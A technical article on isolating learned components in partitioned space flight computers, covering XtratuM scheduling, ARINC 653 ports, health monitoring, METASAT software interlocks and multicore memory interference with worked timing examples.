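Each switch between partitions takes processor time that no partition can use. On the 80 MHz LEON2, Masmano and colleagues measured 27 microseconds per switch: 5 to save the old partition's state, 9 to handle the timer interrupt, 8 to select the next partition and 5 to load its state. They concluded that the overhead stays below 3% if windows are longer than a millisecond.

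In a later test, reported in *Benchmarking Analysis and Characterization of Hypervisors for Space Multi-core Systems*, Muttillo, Tiberi and colleagues found that an early port of XtratuM to a 50 MHz prototype with four LEON4 cores needed much longer, 149 to 151 microseconds. The slower clock explains only part of the difference, since 27 microseconds at 80 MHz would be about 43 at 50 MHz. An integrator therefore needs measurements from the actual processor and hypervisor version, rather than an older figure scaled to the new clock speed.

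Four switches per 100 ms frame take about 0.1% of the processor's time at 27 microseconds each and 0.6% at 150. This share grows when the integrator shortens the frame to reduce the gaps. If the example frame and all its windows were ten times shorter, the worst-case response for the 130 ms inference would fall from 370 to 328 ms, but the four switches would use 1.1% or 6% of the processor. That reduction doesn't justify the extra overhead for a job that takes several frames anyway. Short jobs gain proportionally more, and one that needs 15 ms would finish within 39 ms instead of 75.

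Masmano and colleagues also measured how much work partitions lose to switching. Three partitions each counted upwards as fast as they could, first in a single window of one second and then in ten windows of 0.1 seconds. The extra switching reduced the count by about 0.01%. However, counting needs hardly any memory, so this test would not show the time a neural network loses reloading its parameters into the processor's cache after each gap.

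Independent figures on overhead are scarce, partly because commercial kernels are closed-source. Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes (2026), in *Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel*, complain that researchers cannot study the overhead of products whose source code they cannot see or change. Their open alternative gives partitions separate memory areas but does not yet have time windows.

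### Reserved time and who may use it

A window has to be long enough for its partition's worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the code can take on that processor. Attitude control might need 8 ms in almost every frame and its full 20 ms only in a rare emergency. It can release the processor early, but under XtratuM's fixed schedule no other partition receives the remaining 12 ms. If a partition halts, its windows stay in the schedule and the processor idles through them.

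The most predictable way to use more of the processor is to change the table before launch. If the integrator gives the learned component the spare 10 ms, its window grows to 50 ms and the worst-case response falls from 370 ms to 280 ms (50 × 3 + 130). That figure is dependable because the component gets the extra time in every frame. However, this leaves no spare time for software that grows during the mission.

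Some kernels reallocate processor time while the system runs. VxWorks 653, a partitioning system used on the Boeing 787, has an option that lets designated partitions use time that would otherwise be idle. AIR lets device drivers share the window of the partition they serve, up to a set percentage and only after that partition's critical tasks have finished. These interruptions within a window make AIR's approach to drivers harder to analyse and qualify.

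Letting a learned component borrow unused time shortens its usual response time but not its guaranteed one. If attitude control leaves 12 ms unused in most frames, a learned component that is allowed to borrow it gets 52 ms per frame and finishes its 130 ms of work in three frames instead of four. But attitude control may need its whole window in every frame, so the worst case is still 370 ms. Testers would see the faster response almost every time in ordinary conditions, and they might tune the guidance software to it. The slower response would then first appear when attitude control was busiest, which could be during a difficult manoeuvre.

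Idle time can also be used to save energy. In *A Hypervisor Architecture for Low-Power Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2018), Onaindia, Poggi and colleagues extended XtratuM so that a partition can signal that its task is finished. The hypervisor can then lower the clock frequency or suspend the core until the next task is due. This leaves the table unchanged and gives no partition extra time, so it reduces predictability little as long as the core returns to full speed on time. Changing the supply voltage usually takes a few milliseconds, which would break the time isolation if the hypervisor did it. They therefore put this function in a special partition that can determine when the change is safe.

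### Changing the schedule between mission phases

A satellite's mission has long, predictable phases, such as ascent, orbit insertion and routine operation. Bredereke points out that functions which are inactive in a phase need no processor time during it. Engineers can therefore prepare several schedules before launch and select one for each phase. In the example, a schedule for the final approach to a target could reduce command handling to 10 ms and give the learned component 60 ms, including the spare time. The worst-case response would then be 40 × 3 + 130 = 250 ms.

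XtratuM supports this through multiple plans. Plan 0 runs after a reset and gives the partitions time to initialise, which can take some guest operating systems much longer than others. The system cannot return to it without another reset. Plan 1 is for maintenance, and the integrator defines the rest. Only partitions with special rights may request a change of plan, and an ordinary request takes effect at the end of the current major frame, after every partition has had its remaining windows. After a serious error, XtratuM can cut off the current window and start the maintenance plan at once. The manual advises giving the first window of that plan to a partition with special rights, so that repairs can begin immediately.

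Each plan is as predictable as a single fixed schedule, but the change between two plans needs its own analysis. Suppose attitude control runs at 0–20 ms in one plan and at 80–100 ms in the next. Both plans start it every 100 ms, yet 180 ms pass between its last start under the old plan and its first under the new one. Integrators can avoid this by keeping critical windows at the same place in every plan. An inference in progress during the change runs partly under each plan, so neither plan's response time applies to it. The number of changes to check also grows quickly with the number of plans, reaching twelve for four plans that can follow each other in any order.

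Lukić and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and SYSGO reconfigure an avionics computer while it runs. PikeOS cannot create new partitions at run time, but it can start and stop those that the integrator planned in advance. In their demonstration, when a partition fails, a spare partition from outside the schedule takes over its window, so the timing of the other partitions does not change. They say the main difficulties are verifying every configuration the system can reach and controlling the transitions between them. For a learned component, the spare could run a simpler algorithm for the same task, provided that the algorithm's worst-case execution time fits the window.

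## Messages between partitions and the handling of faults

Partitions have separate memory and time windows, but they still have to exchange data. For example, a distance estimate has to reach the software that steers the spacecraft. Partitions send this data as messages through ports, under rules that the integrator fixes before launch. If a partition fails and its messages stop, other software has to detect the failure and respond. The hypervisor's health monitor handles some failures, but it misses some of those that are most likely in a learned component.

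### Sampling ports and queuing ports

ARINC 653 defines two kinds of port, and XtratuM provides both. A channel connects the sender's port to the port of each receiver. The hypervisor copies the sender's message into its own buffer, then gives the receiver a copy when the receiver requests it. The partitions therefore never share memory. A receiver gets either the whole message or nothing, so it cannot receive half of a new distance estimate and half of an old one.

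In a sampling port, each new message overwrites the last, and reading a message does not remove it. One sender can serve several receivers. Sampling ports suit sensor readings and distance estimates, because the receiver needs the newest value and loses nothing important if it skips one.

A queuing port stores messages in order and delivers them to a single receiver. This suits commands, because none should be lost and their order matters. The queue has a fixed length, and if it is full, XtratuM immediately returns an error to the sender, which has to try again later. ARINC 653 also lets a process wait until there is room, as *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (2015) describes.

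Telling the sender that a queue is full creates a small security problem, because the receiver could send signals back through a channel meant to be one-way by choosing when to empty the queue. The formal model in *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) prevents this by dropping messages without an error when the queue is full. That may be right for a satellite shared by competing customers, but it is a poor choice for safety, because the sender never learns that a command was lost.

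### What the integrator fixes in advance

Suppose the learned component from the earlier examples estimates the distance to a target. The integrator could give it a sampling channel for sending messages of up to 32 bytes to attitude control (which also steers the approach in this example) and command handling. A queuing channel in the other direction could carry up to eight commands of 256 bytes each.

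Both kinds of port are one-way, and partitions cannot change the sender or receiver while the system runs, as Lukić, Friedrich and Durak explain in *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653–Compliant Avionics*. A partition that needs a reply therefore needs a second channel. In the example, the learned component has no channel to the input/output partition that controls the thrusters, so it cannot send thruster commands, whatever its software does. Sending also fails if a partition tries to use another partition's port or a receive-only port.

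The hypervisor does not examine the contents of a message, so the developers at both ends have to agree on its format, including data types and byte order. If one team sends a distance in metres and the other reads it as centimetres, the message still passes every check.

### How a receiver recognises an old message

A sampling port can hold the same message for hours after its sender has failed. The integrator can guard against this by setting a refresh period, the longest time a message counts as valid. When a partition reads the port, XtratuM compares the message's age with this period and sets a validity flag. It still delivers an expired message, so the receiver's code has to check the flag. The refresh period is optional, and without it the receiver gets no warning.

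The flag reflects how long ago the sender wrote the message, but the data in it can be much older. In the earlier timing example, attitude control read a message that was 40 ms old but based on an image that was 410 ms old. If the camera freezes, the network can keep producing new messages from the same old image, and the flag will show all of them as valid. The sender should therefore include the time of the image in each message. It should also never resend its last result on a timer, because the messages would look fresh even after inference had stopped.

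The port checks the size and age of a message, but catching a wrong distance takes a safety monitor that judges the value itself.

### Input/output servers

An input/output partition shared by several others works as a server, taking requests through one port and returning results through another. XtratuM lets the server's developers decide the order in which it handles requests, such as by priority or by time of arrival.

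CNES, the French space agency, has developed a generic server so that projects do not have to write their own. It is one of three reusable partitions for payload software. The second manages operating modes and data loading, and the third handles faults in the computer. Projects configure these partitions and connect their own device drivers through a dedicated interface. All three are qualified at level B, and CNES offers kits to support qualification. Two more, for instrumentation and for saving the system's state, were planned but not yet developed.

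Every request for the device passes through the server, so the server is a natural place to reject dangerous ones. However, these checks add code to a partition that may already be highly critical.

### The health monitor

ARINC 653 requires a health monitor, and XtratuM's receives fault reports from three sources. Most reports come from processor traps, for example when a program accesses forbidden memory or executes an undefined instruction. Software in a partition can also report a failed check, for example when a guest operating system detects that its data is corrupted. The third source is XtratuM's checks of its own state and that of the partitions.

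Some arithmetic errors reach the health monitor on one processor but not on another. A SPARC processor traps when a program divides an integer by zero, but a RISC-V processor returns a fixed result and continues. Many neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, which normally doesn't trap on either processor. An error there produces a special value such as "infinity" or "not a number", which can spread through the network's later layers to the output.

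The guest operating system is responsible for handling missed deadlines, because XtratuM has no information about the deadlines of tasks inside a partition. An operating system with an ARINC 653 interface can detect a missed deadline and raise an exception. A guest can also use XtratuM's execution-time clock to detect that a task has used too much processor time.

XtratuM attempts to identify where a fault started and handles it at a higher level. If an application fails, its operating system or the hypervisor can respond, but if the operating system fails, only the hypervisor can. The integrator chooses the reaction to each kind of fault from a fixed list, and can choose differently for each partition.

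| Reaction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ignore | XtratuM does nothing |
| Propagate | XtratuM passes the fault to the partition's own operating system |
| Shutdown | XtratuM sends the partition an interrupt that tells it to shut down |
| Restart (warm or cold) | XtratuM restarts the partition |
| Suspend | XtratuM stops the partition until a system partition resumes it |
| Halt | XtratuM stops the partition and releases its resources |
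| Maintenance | XtratuM switches to the maintenance schedule at once |

The integrator can configure XtratuM to log a fault as well as react to it. Each log entry records the kind of fault, the partition, the time and, where available, the contents of the processor's registers. System partitions, which have special rights, can read the log and take further action. Masmano and colleagues suggest stopping a faulty partition and having a system partition start a dormant substitute, ideally one written by a different team so that it does not contain the same bug.

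For a partition running Linux, the integrator probably has to propagate some memory faults to Linux. Linux normally handles many of these faults itself, for example by loading a page of a program when the program first uses it. If XtratuM restarted the partition at every memory fault, Linux might never finish starting. The other partitions are still protected when a fault is propagated, because the MMU has already blocked the access, but unqualified software then decides what to do next.

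### Faults the health monitor misses

Many failures of a learned component trigger no trap or failed check. As the tensor example showed, an overrun inside the partition's own memory can damage the model without any sign of a fault. If an inference process crashes, Linux can end it while the rest of the partition keeps running normally. Unless someone has configured Linux to report the crash, the hypervisor detects no fault, because the partition still uses its windows normally.

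An endless loop looks even more like normal work because the processor executes valid instructions on permitted memory, so XtratuM treats the loop like any long inference. The only sign of trouble outside the partition is that new messages stop arriving.

### A hung inference, from the last message to the restart

Suppose the learned component has the same 40 ms windows and 130 ms inferences as in the earlier example, and a new image arrives every 500 ms, starting at 90 ms. The component writes an estimate at 460 ms, 960 ms and so on. The integrator sets the refresh period to 600 ms, which is long enough for normal operation but short enough to reveal a missing estimate quickly.

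The component writes its first estimate at 460 ms, but its second inference enters an endless loop, so it writes nothing at 960 ms. Attitude control reads the port at 1,000 ms and gets the first estimate again. This message is 540 ms old and still valid, so attitude control has no sign of a fault. At 1,100 ms the message is 640 ms old, and XtratuM marks it as invalid.

Attitude control now has to work without a new estimate. It could keep using the last distance, but the spacecraft is still moving. It could also extrapolate by subtracting the distance travelled since the last image, about 20 cm after 1.01 seconds at 0.2 metres per second. Other options are to switch to another sensor or stop the approach. The developers of attitude control have to program and test this choice in advance, because neither the port nor the hypervisor makes it.

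Command handling also receives the estimates, and in this example the integrator has made it a system partition. It reads the port in its own window and finds an invalid message at 1,120, 1,220 and 1,320 ms. After the third, it calls XtratuM to restart the learned component. Waiting for three invalid readings avoids a restart when an estimate is only slightly late.

If Linux needs 4 seconds of processor time to start and load the model, this takes 100 windows, or about 10 seconds. The component is ready at 11.29 seconds, receives its next image at 11.59 and writes an estimate at 11.96, which attitude control reads at 12.0 seconds. Attitude control has gone 10.9 seconds without a valid estimate, while the spacecraft moved about 2.2 metres closer. If attitude control extrapolated throughout with a speed that was wrong by 1 cm per second, its distance estimate would be off by about 12 cm.

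A timer inside the partition that went off after 180 ms of processor time would detect the loop at 1,070 ms, a quarter of a second before command handling reacts. This saves little time if all of Linux then has to restart. Restarting only the inference process could save much more, but this requires Linux itself to be working. Command handling is still needed in case the whole partition freezes.

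A restart also does not help if a particular kind of image causes the loop. The component would hang again as soon as it received a similar view of the target, and the cycle would continue throughout the approach. The developers of command handling should therefore limit the number of restarts and have the software then suspend the component and leave the task to a substitute or a different sensor.

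### The METASAT demonstrator

METASAT, a European research project that ran from January 2023 to December 2024, combined these mechanisms in a prototype of a satellite instrument computer. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the project, and the satellite manufacturer OHB supplied the instrument software. The prototype ran on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and had four RISC-V cores and a small GPU. It was an early proof of feasibility and was not ready to fly.

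The slides *Software Interlocks in the METASAT Project* (Hönle and Kosmidis, 2024) show seven partitions on XtratuM/NG, the current version of the XtratuM hypervisor. One runs OHB's instrument control software, at criticality category C. Two run software interlocks, small programs at the higher category B that protect the hardware if the control software malfunctions. A fourth, which the project treated as experimental, uses machine learning to detect faults in the instrument's housekeeping data (readings of its condition, such as temperatures). A fifth is an input/output server that provides the network connection. The last two, at category D, detect clouds and ships in satellite images.

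The project's official report gives a total of eight partitions (*Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database). The eighth is probably a partition that manages access to the GPU. *A RISC-V Multicore and GPU SoC Platform with a Qualifiable Software Stack* (Solé i Bonet, Wolf and Kosmidis, 2025) describes this partition, but the slides do not show it, and none of these sources explicitly identifies it as the eighth.

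The main connections in the instrument part of the demonstrator are as follows. In the tests, both hardware units were chips for serial communication.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ground station, through the input/output server | Instrument control software | Commands, with telemetry returning the same way |
| Simulated instrument, through the input/output server | Instrument partitions | Housekeeping data |
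| Instrument control software | Hardware unit 1 | Control commands, if the type A interlock allows access |
| Type A interlock | Hardware unit 1 | Its own control commands after a takeover |
| Instrument control software | Type B interlock | Commands for hardware unit 2 |
| Type B interlock | Hardware unit 2 | Forwarded commands |
| Instrument control software | Interlocks | Status requests, which the interlocks answer |

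The machine-learning fault detector has no connection to either hardware unit in this diagram. A false alarm could mislead software that relies on it, but the detector cannot operate the hardware directly. The cloud and ship detectors are even more isolated. They did not need a camera because their developers built the test images into the programs.

### How the interlocks take control

OHB had previously built interlocks in hardware. According to Hönle and Kosmidis, a hardware interlock usually has only simple functions, takes up space in the electronics, costs a lot to change during a project and is hard to adapt once the satellite is in orbit. A software interlock avoids these problems. It also lets OHB keep the complex control software at category C, since only the small interlock needs the more rigorous development of category B.

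The type A interlock monitors housekeeping data against an upper and a lower limit. Suppose the control software regulates a temperature with a heater, and a fault makes it leave the heater on. The software is still running and causes no trap, so the health monitor does not react. When the temperature crosses the upper limit, the interlock blocks the control software's access to the hardware and takes over with its own simple control, which in this case switches the heater off. The interlock restores access once the temperature is acceptable again.

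The control software may not have recovered when the interlock gives back control. In Hönle and Kosmidis's example, the interlock takes over at both the upper and the lower limit, and the control software eventually steers correctly again. Designers have to decide how far a value must return into the safe range before the interlock gives back control. If the margin is too small, still-faulty software could push the value over the limit again almost immediately, and control would keep switching between the software and the interlock.

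Hönle and Kosmidis do not explain how the interlock blocks access. Satellite Evolution Group's report on the project's progress mentions a new hypervisor feature that lets system partitions change the memory permissions of other partitions, and the interlock may use it to remove the control software's access to the device registers. If so, the control software's next attempt to use the hardware would cause a memory fault, and the integrator would have to choose a reaction that does not restart the control software every time. The feature also makes system partitions more dangerous, because a faulty one could cut healthy software off from its hardware. In the older XtratuM that Masmano and colleagues describe, special rights did not allow a partition to break the isolation.

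The type B interlock works more like an input/output server. The control software cannot write to hardware unit 2 directly, so it sends commands to the interlock, which forwards them. If the commands come too often, the interlock intervenes. This can protect a device that frequent switching would damage, even if each command is harmless on its own. The interlock does not need to wait for a bad temperature reading, but it would not stop a harmful command sent at a normal rate.

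Both interlocks guard conventional software in METASAT. They could guard a learned controller in much the same way, because they check measurements and command rates regardless of how the controller was made. They share a processor and a hypervisor with the software they guard, so a failure of either could disable the controller and its interlock together. A hardware interlock on a separate circuit could keep working after such a failure.

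### What the tests showed

The team tested the instrument software with housekeeping data from EnMAP, a German Earth observation satellite. They replayed recordings from orbit and from earlier ground tests, and extended them with simulated data. Other test equipment stood in for the satellite platform and the ground station, sending commands and displaying telemetry.

According to CORDIS, all eight partitions ran successfully in parallel. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC coordinated METASAT project wraps up with ground-breaking European innovation in space* (2024) also reports that the team connected the machine-learning fault detector to OHB's control software and its housekeeping data. These results show that the parts can work together on one computer. Neither source reports how quickly the interlocks reacted, how often they intervened unnecessarily or how many faults the detector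 found. Hönle and Kosmidis expect the design to reduce verification effort but do not say by how much.

A test with replayed data also cannot show whether the interlock's simple control would rescue the instrument once it takes over. A recorded temperature above the limit can trigger the interlock, but it will not fall when the interlock switches off a heater. Engineers need a simulation that responds to the interlock's commands, or the instrument itself, to test this.

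Solé i Bonet and colleagues found that cloud detection took 32.7 seconds in an XtratuM partition on an ordinary core and 33.2 seconds without the hypervisor, so partitioning caused no measurable slowdown. Ship detection took 665 seconds. An AI accelerator built into the cores reduced the times to 17.4 seconds for cloud detection and 290 seconds for ship detection. When the two programs ran at the same time on different cores, they generally took 1.05 to 1.2 times as long as they did alone, but cloud detection took more than five times as long when both needed the GPU.

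## Interference through shared caches and memory on multicore processors

On a single core, only one partition runs at a time, so it has the cache, the bus and the memory to itself. Fixed windows therefore prevent most timing interference between partitions. Rapita Systems, a supplier of timing-analysis tools, points out one exception, which is that a partition can start a DMA transfer that continues after its window closes and slows the next partition's memory accesses. The operating system has to prevent such overlaps.

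On a multicore processor, partitions on different cores run at the same time and compete for the hardware between the cores and the memory. The resulting delays are called interference. A program can cause them while using only its own memory and running only in its own time windows, so neither the page tables nor the schedule prevents them.

### The path from a core to memory

A core that needs data looks first in its private level 1 cache, then in a larger level 2 cache that several cores usually share. If neither has the data, the request goes over a bus to the memory controller, which fetches it from main memory (DRAM). Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled this path on a Raspberry Pi 4. They found that cores can delay each other at the shared cache, the bus and the DRAM,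 and that one core can also remove data from another's private cache. On this chip, everything in a level 1 cache must also be in the level 2 cache, so when one core's data pushes a line out of level 2, another core can lose the same line from its level 1 cache.

DRAM consists of banks that work in parallel, each a grid of rows. A bank has to copy a whole row into a buffer before the processor can read from it. Further reads from that row are quick, but switching to another row takes about 45 to 65 nanoseconds, a figure that has hardly changed over several generations of memory. If every request needs a different row of the same bank, and each request fetches 64 bytes, the memory delivers only

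64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB per second

In *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) measured 1.04 GB per second for this worst case on an Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX, which has a peak rate of 204.8 GB per second.

In tests on a Raspberry Pi 5, three cores writing to a single bank slowed a memory-reading program on the fourth core by a factor of 88, although together they wrote less than 440 MB per second. When the three cores instead read from all banks, they produced the most traffic of any test but caused the least slowdown. The amount of traffic a program produces is therefore a poor guide to the delay it can cause.

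The stress programs used addresses selected to hit one bank, but ordinary code could do the same by accident. In the memory layout that Sullivan and colleagues tested on the Raspberry Pi 5, addresses 32 KiB apart usually fall in the same bank. Suppose a matrix has rows of 8,192 four-byte numbers. A badly written routine that reads down a column moves 32 KiB at each step.

### Why inference is a demanding neighbour

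Neural networks differ in how much data they load from memory for each operation. A convolutional layer that produces a 64 × 64 map uses each of its weights 4,096 times, so it does many operations per byte loaded. A language model generating one word fragment (a token) uses most weights once, for one multiplication and one addition. If a weight takes half a byte, that is four operations per byte. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that a modern desktop or server processor could do about 20 operations in the time it takes to load a byte. The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for weights, and how fast it generates tokens depends on how many bytes it moves.

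*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a language model with eight billion parameters that reads 15.2 GB from memory for every token, while the robot control and perception tasks in the study move at most 1.6 GB per run. On Nvidia's DGX Spark, where the processor cores and the GPU share one memory, running a language model on the GPU made a mix of four such tasks 1.7 to 2.5 times slower. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the tasks did not slow down in the same test.

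On the DGX Spark, the GPU has the advantage in competing for memory because it can have thousands of requests in progress at once, while a processor core has only a few. Restricting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing units hardly helped. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) describes the same problem for robots in general, with control threads waiting behind memory-bound work when memory becomes unreliable.

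A model of this size would not fit in the GR740's 512 MiB. The smaller image networks that space computers can hold often interfere less with other cores, as the two image programs in METASAT usually did. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, spread an image network over the four cores of a Texas Instruments chip. Most layers took about as many cycles as on one core. The main exception was the input layer, where the cores interfered heavily with one another. This layer only copies data, so it has no arithmetic during which the memory could serve waiting requests.

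A neural network's architecture also affects its use of the shared cache. Khelassi and colleagues counted level 2 cache accesses during matrix multiplication and found far more when the dimension that the two matrices share was much larger than the other two. Matrices of this shape are common in language models.

### A missed deadline with every partition inside its limits

*SP-IMPact* (Costa, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a board with four Arm Cortex-A53 cores and the Bao hypervisor. One core ran Linux with a benchmark that finds corners in an image, while a program on the other three cores continuously wrote to a 1 MiB buffer, the size of the shared cache. The benchmark took 4.37 ms alone and 9.83 ms with the other cores active, or 2.25 times as long.

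Suppose this benchmark is part of a control task that must send a steering command every 20 ms. The integrator measures an execution time of 4.37 ms and gives the task an 8 ms window, which leaves a generous reserve. The learned component runs on the other three cores. The task can slow down by a factor of up to 8 / 4.37 = 1.83 and still finish within its window.

At a slowdown of 2.25, the window closes while the task still has 1.83 ms of work left. The task continues when its next window opens and finishes 21.83 ms after it started, well past its deadline, so the next job starts late. If the software never skips a job, the task falls another 1.83 ms behind in every frame, and after six frames it is more than a whole job behind.

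The learned component has used only its own memory and windows, and the hypervisor has started and stopped every partition on time, so the health monitor receives no report unless the guest operating system checks the deadline itself. Testing the control task alone would not have revealed the problem either, because the task then finishes with almost half its window to spare.

Costa and colleagues used a stress program as the neighbour, which is harsher than many neural networks. But Zhang and Ma measured a range of 1.7 to 2.5 with real inference, which includes the 1.83 at which this task fails. Zhang and Ma's hardware was very different, so an integrator would have to measure the actual computer.

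### Dividing the cache

Cache partitioning gives each partition its own part of the shared cache, so that one partition cannot push out another's data. The usual method, cache colouring, needs no special hardware. A physical address determines where in the cache its data can go, and the hypervisor chooses which physical pages a partition receives. It can therefore sort pages into groups, called colours, that never compete for the same cache space. The number of colours is

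cache size / (ways × page size)

where the ways are the number of places in which the cache can store a given line. The 1 MiB cache on Costa and colleagues' board has 16 ways, which gives 1 MiB / (16 × 4 KiB) = 16 colours. Bao uses only eight, because a finer division would split the private caches too.

Colouring reduces interference but leaves each partition with less of the cache. With the other cores idle, the corner benchmark ran 1.45 times slower with two of the eight colours than with the whole cache, and 1.18 times slower with five. When the other cores were active, two colours reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.25 to 1.94, and four reduced it to 1.80. In the example, the task would take 8.48 ms with two colours and still miss its deadline. With four, it would take 7.87 ms and meet the deadline by 0.13 ms, leaving little safety margin.

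The remaining delay comes from hardware that colouring does not divide, including the bus and the memory. Even the cache can remain a bottleneck, because each of its banks serves a limited number of requests at a time. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an experiment on older Arm cores in which requests to one cache bank slowed another core's task up to tenfold, although the task had its own part of the cache.

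A learned component may run almost as fast with a small share of the cache. If its weights take up several megabytes and it uses each of them once per inference, they would not stay in a 1 MiB cache even if the component had all of it. The integrator can then give most of the cache colours to the control task. However, colouring scatters a partition's memory across non-adjacent pages, so a camera that writes whole images by DMA needs an IOMMU to make its buffer appear contiguous.

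### Limiting memory bandwidth

A bandwidth budget limits how often a core may access memory. MemGuard, a Linux-based tool from 2013, is the standard example. It gives each core a budget of Q accesses per period P. A hardware counter in the core counts the accesses and raises an interrupt when the budget runs out. MemGuard then occupies the core until the next period begins with a task that needs no memory. If each access moves 64 bytes, the core gets at most 64 × Q / P bytes per second.

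Short periods give finer control but cause more timer interrupts. The developers of a rival tool, MemPol, reported that MemGuard slowed a program by a factor of 1.79 at a period of 32 microseconds, even when the program never exhausted its budget. Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, repeated the test and traced most of the slowdown to the setup. The original test had used an old version of MemGuard and run the program on the core that handled timer interrupts for all the others. With a newer version, the factor was 1.09.

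MemGuard runs inside the Linux kernel, so it is unsuitable when Linux itself must be restrained. *H-MBR* (Oliveira, Costa and colleagues, 2025) moved the budgets into Bao, where a partition cannot change them. The tests used the same type of board and the same corner benchmark as the worked example. Without budgets, the neighbours slowed the benchmark by a factor of 2.3. A budget of 100 accesses per 10 microseconds reduced this factor to 1.45, and halving the budget brought the benchmark close to the speed it reaches when running alone. The timer interrupts reduced the restricted partition's speed by 14.3% at a period of 1 microsecond but by less than 1% at 10 microseconds. They did not slow the critical partition, which had its own core.

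Applying these factors to the 4.37 ms task with its 8 ms window gives the following run times:

| Arrangement | Slowdown | Run time | Within 8 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 1.00 | 4.37 ms | Yes |
| Three cores writing, no protection | 2.25 | 9.83 ms | No |
| Two of eight cache colours | 1.94 | 8.48 ms | No |
| Four of eight cache colours | 1.80 | 7.87 ms | Barely |
| Budget of 100 accesses per 10 µs | 1.45 | 6.34 ms | Yes |

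Limiting memory bandwidth slows the learned component, and a strict guarantee slows it greatly. On a simulated four-core RISC-V processor, Sullivan and colleagues looked for a budget that would keep a critical program's slowdown to about 10% whatever the other three cores did. They arrived at 53 MB per second, although those cores could draw more than 5 GB per second without a limit. At 53 MB per second, a network that reads 10 MB of weights for each image would need at least 189 ms to read them, instead of about 2 ms. In the earlier schedule with a 40 ms window in every 100 ms, its worst-case response would rise from 370 ms to at least 489 ms. The eight-billion-parameter language model would need almost five minutes per token.

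The budget has to be so low because all the accesses might go to one bank. Sullivan and colleagues therefore designed a circuit that applies the budget to each bank separately. With eight banks, a program that spreads its accesses evenly can use up to eight times as much memory bandwidth. In the simulation, ordinary programs ran 5.74 times faster on average than under a single overall budget, and the critical program slowed by a factor of at most 1.13. The circuit added less than 0.5% to the chip's area but lowered the maximum clock speed by 3%, and no commercial processor has it.

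Processor makers have started to build simpler limits into hardware, which removes the overhead of interrupts. Intel's version has been available for years, but Sullivan and colleagues cite tests in which even its strictest setting did not isolate real-time programs well enough. Arm's version, Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM), can set a minimum and a maximum bandwidth, and RISC-V has a similar specification. Both have been slow to reach products. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) found no off-the-shelf processor with MPAM, and Zhang and Ma report that the DGX Spark's firmware does not enable it. None of these specifications sets budgets for individual memory banks, although Sullivan and colleagues argue that chip makers could interpret the existing budget as applying to each bank without changing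 the interface.

### Keeping the other cores quiet

The integrator can also leave the other cores idle while a critical partition runs. This removes all interference between cores, but in the example three cores would be idle for 8 ms in every 20 ms. The learned component would lose 40% of its time, and the four-core computer would lose 30% of its total capacity.

A less drastic option is to separate only the programs that interfere strongly. Khelassi and colleagues propose a table of how much the tasks in each pair slow each other down. Linux then freezes some tasks so that the worst pairs never run together. The table's accuracy depends on measurements, and a learned component with a new architecture would need new measurements.

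Leaving other cores idle does not protect a control task if an accelerator keeps using the shared memory. Zhang and Ma tested a method that paused GPU inference whenever a control task was running, and the worst-affected task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines. The pause took effect only after the network had finished its current pass, which took around 70 ms for one token on the test machine, while the control tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms. Their own scheduler, Ripple, divides each pass into small groups of layers with known memory traffic. It releases a group only if the control tasks have enough time to spare, and it kept missed deadlines below 2%. That rate may still be too high for a critical control loop on a spacecraft, though a household robot may tolerate it.

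*MultiVic* (2025) presents a research processor for neural networks whose cores never compete for memory access. Each core computes from its own local memory, and a central core moves data between these memories and the main memory on a fixed schedule. The design was still faster than a single large processor, but wiring congestion limited the test chip to 16 cores.

### Allowing for interference in execution-time bounds

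Engineers can reserve time for interference instead of preventing it. They determine how long the critical task could take alongside the most disruptive workloads on the other cores and make its window that long. In the example, the task would need a window of at least 9.83 ms instead of 4.37 ms, and more than half of it would go unused whenever the other cores caused no interference.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, who work at Airbus and French research institutes, add a margin for interference to every execution-time bound. They focus on ordinary multicore processors because they think aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators. Their tool turns a trained network into simple C code whose worst-case execution time engineers can calculate. Spreading an image network over four cores reduced the calculated bound by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because the two slowest layers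 could not run in parallel. The four-core bound excludes the interference margin, so if interference added more than about 8%, running the network on one core and leaving the others idle would guarantee a shorter execution time.

Sizing the margin requires finding the worst neighbour, which is difficult to do by testing. The neighbours that Costa and colleagues used wrote continuously to memory but did not target a single bank, so their factor of 2.25 is not an upper limit. A factor like the 88 on the Raspberry Pi 5 would turn 4.37 ms into 385 ms, too long for any reasonable window. A margin is therefore practical only if the system also limits what the neighbours can do.

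De-RISC, a European project that began in 2019, built tools for measuring interference on space computers. It combined XtratuM with NOEL-V, a RISC-V processor design from Cobham Gaisler (now Frontgrade Gaisler). *De-RISC*, by Gómez Molinero, Masmano and colleagues, describes a statistics unit, developed by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, that connects to the cores' shared bus. Besides counting each core's accesses, as an ordinary counter does, the unit records how many cycles each core has waited because of each of the others, and the longest time that each type of access has taken.

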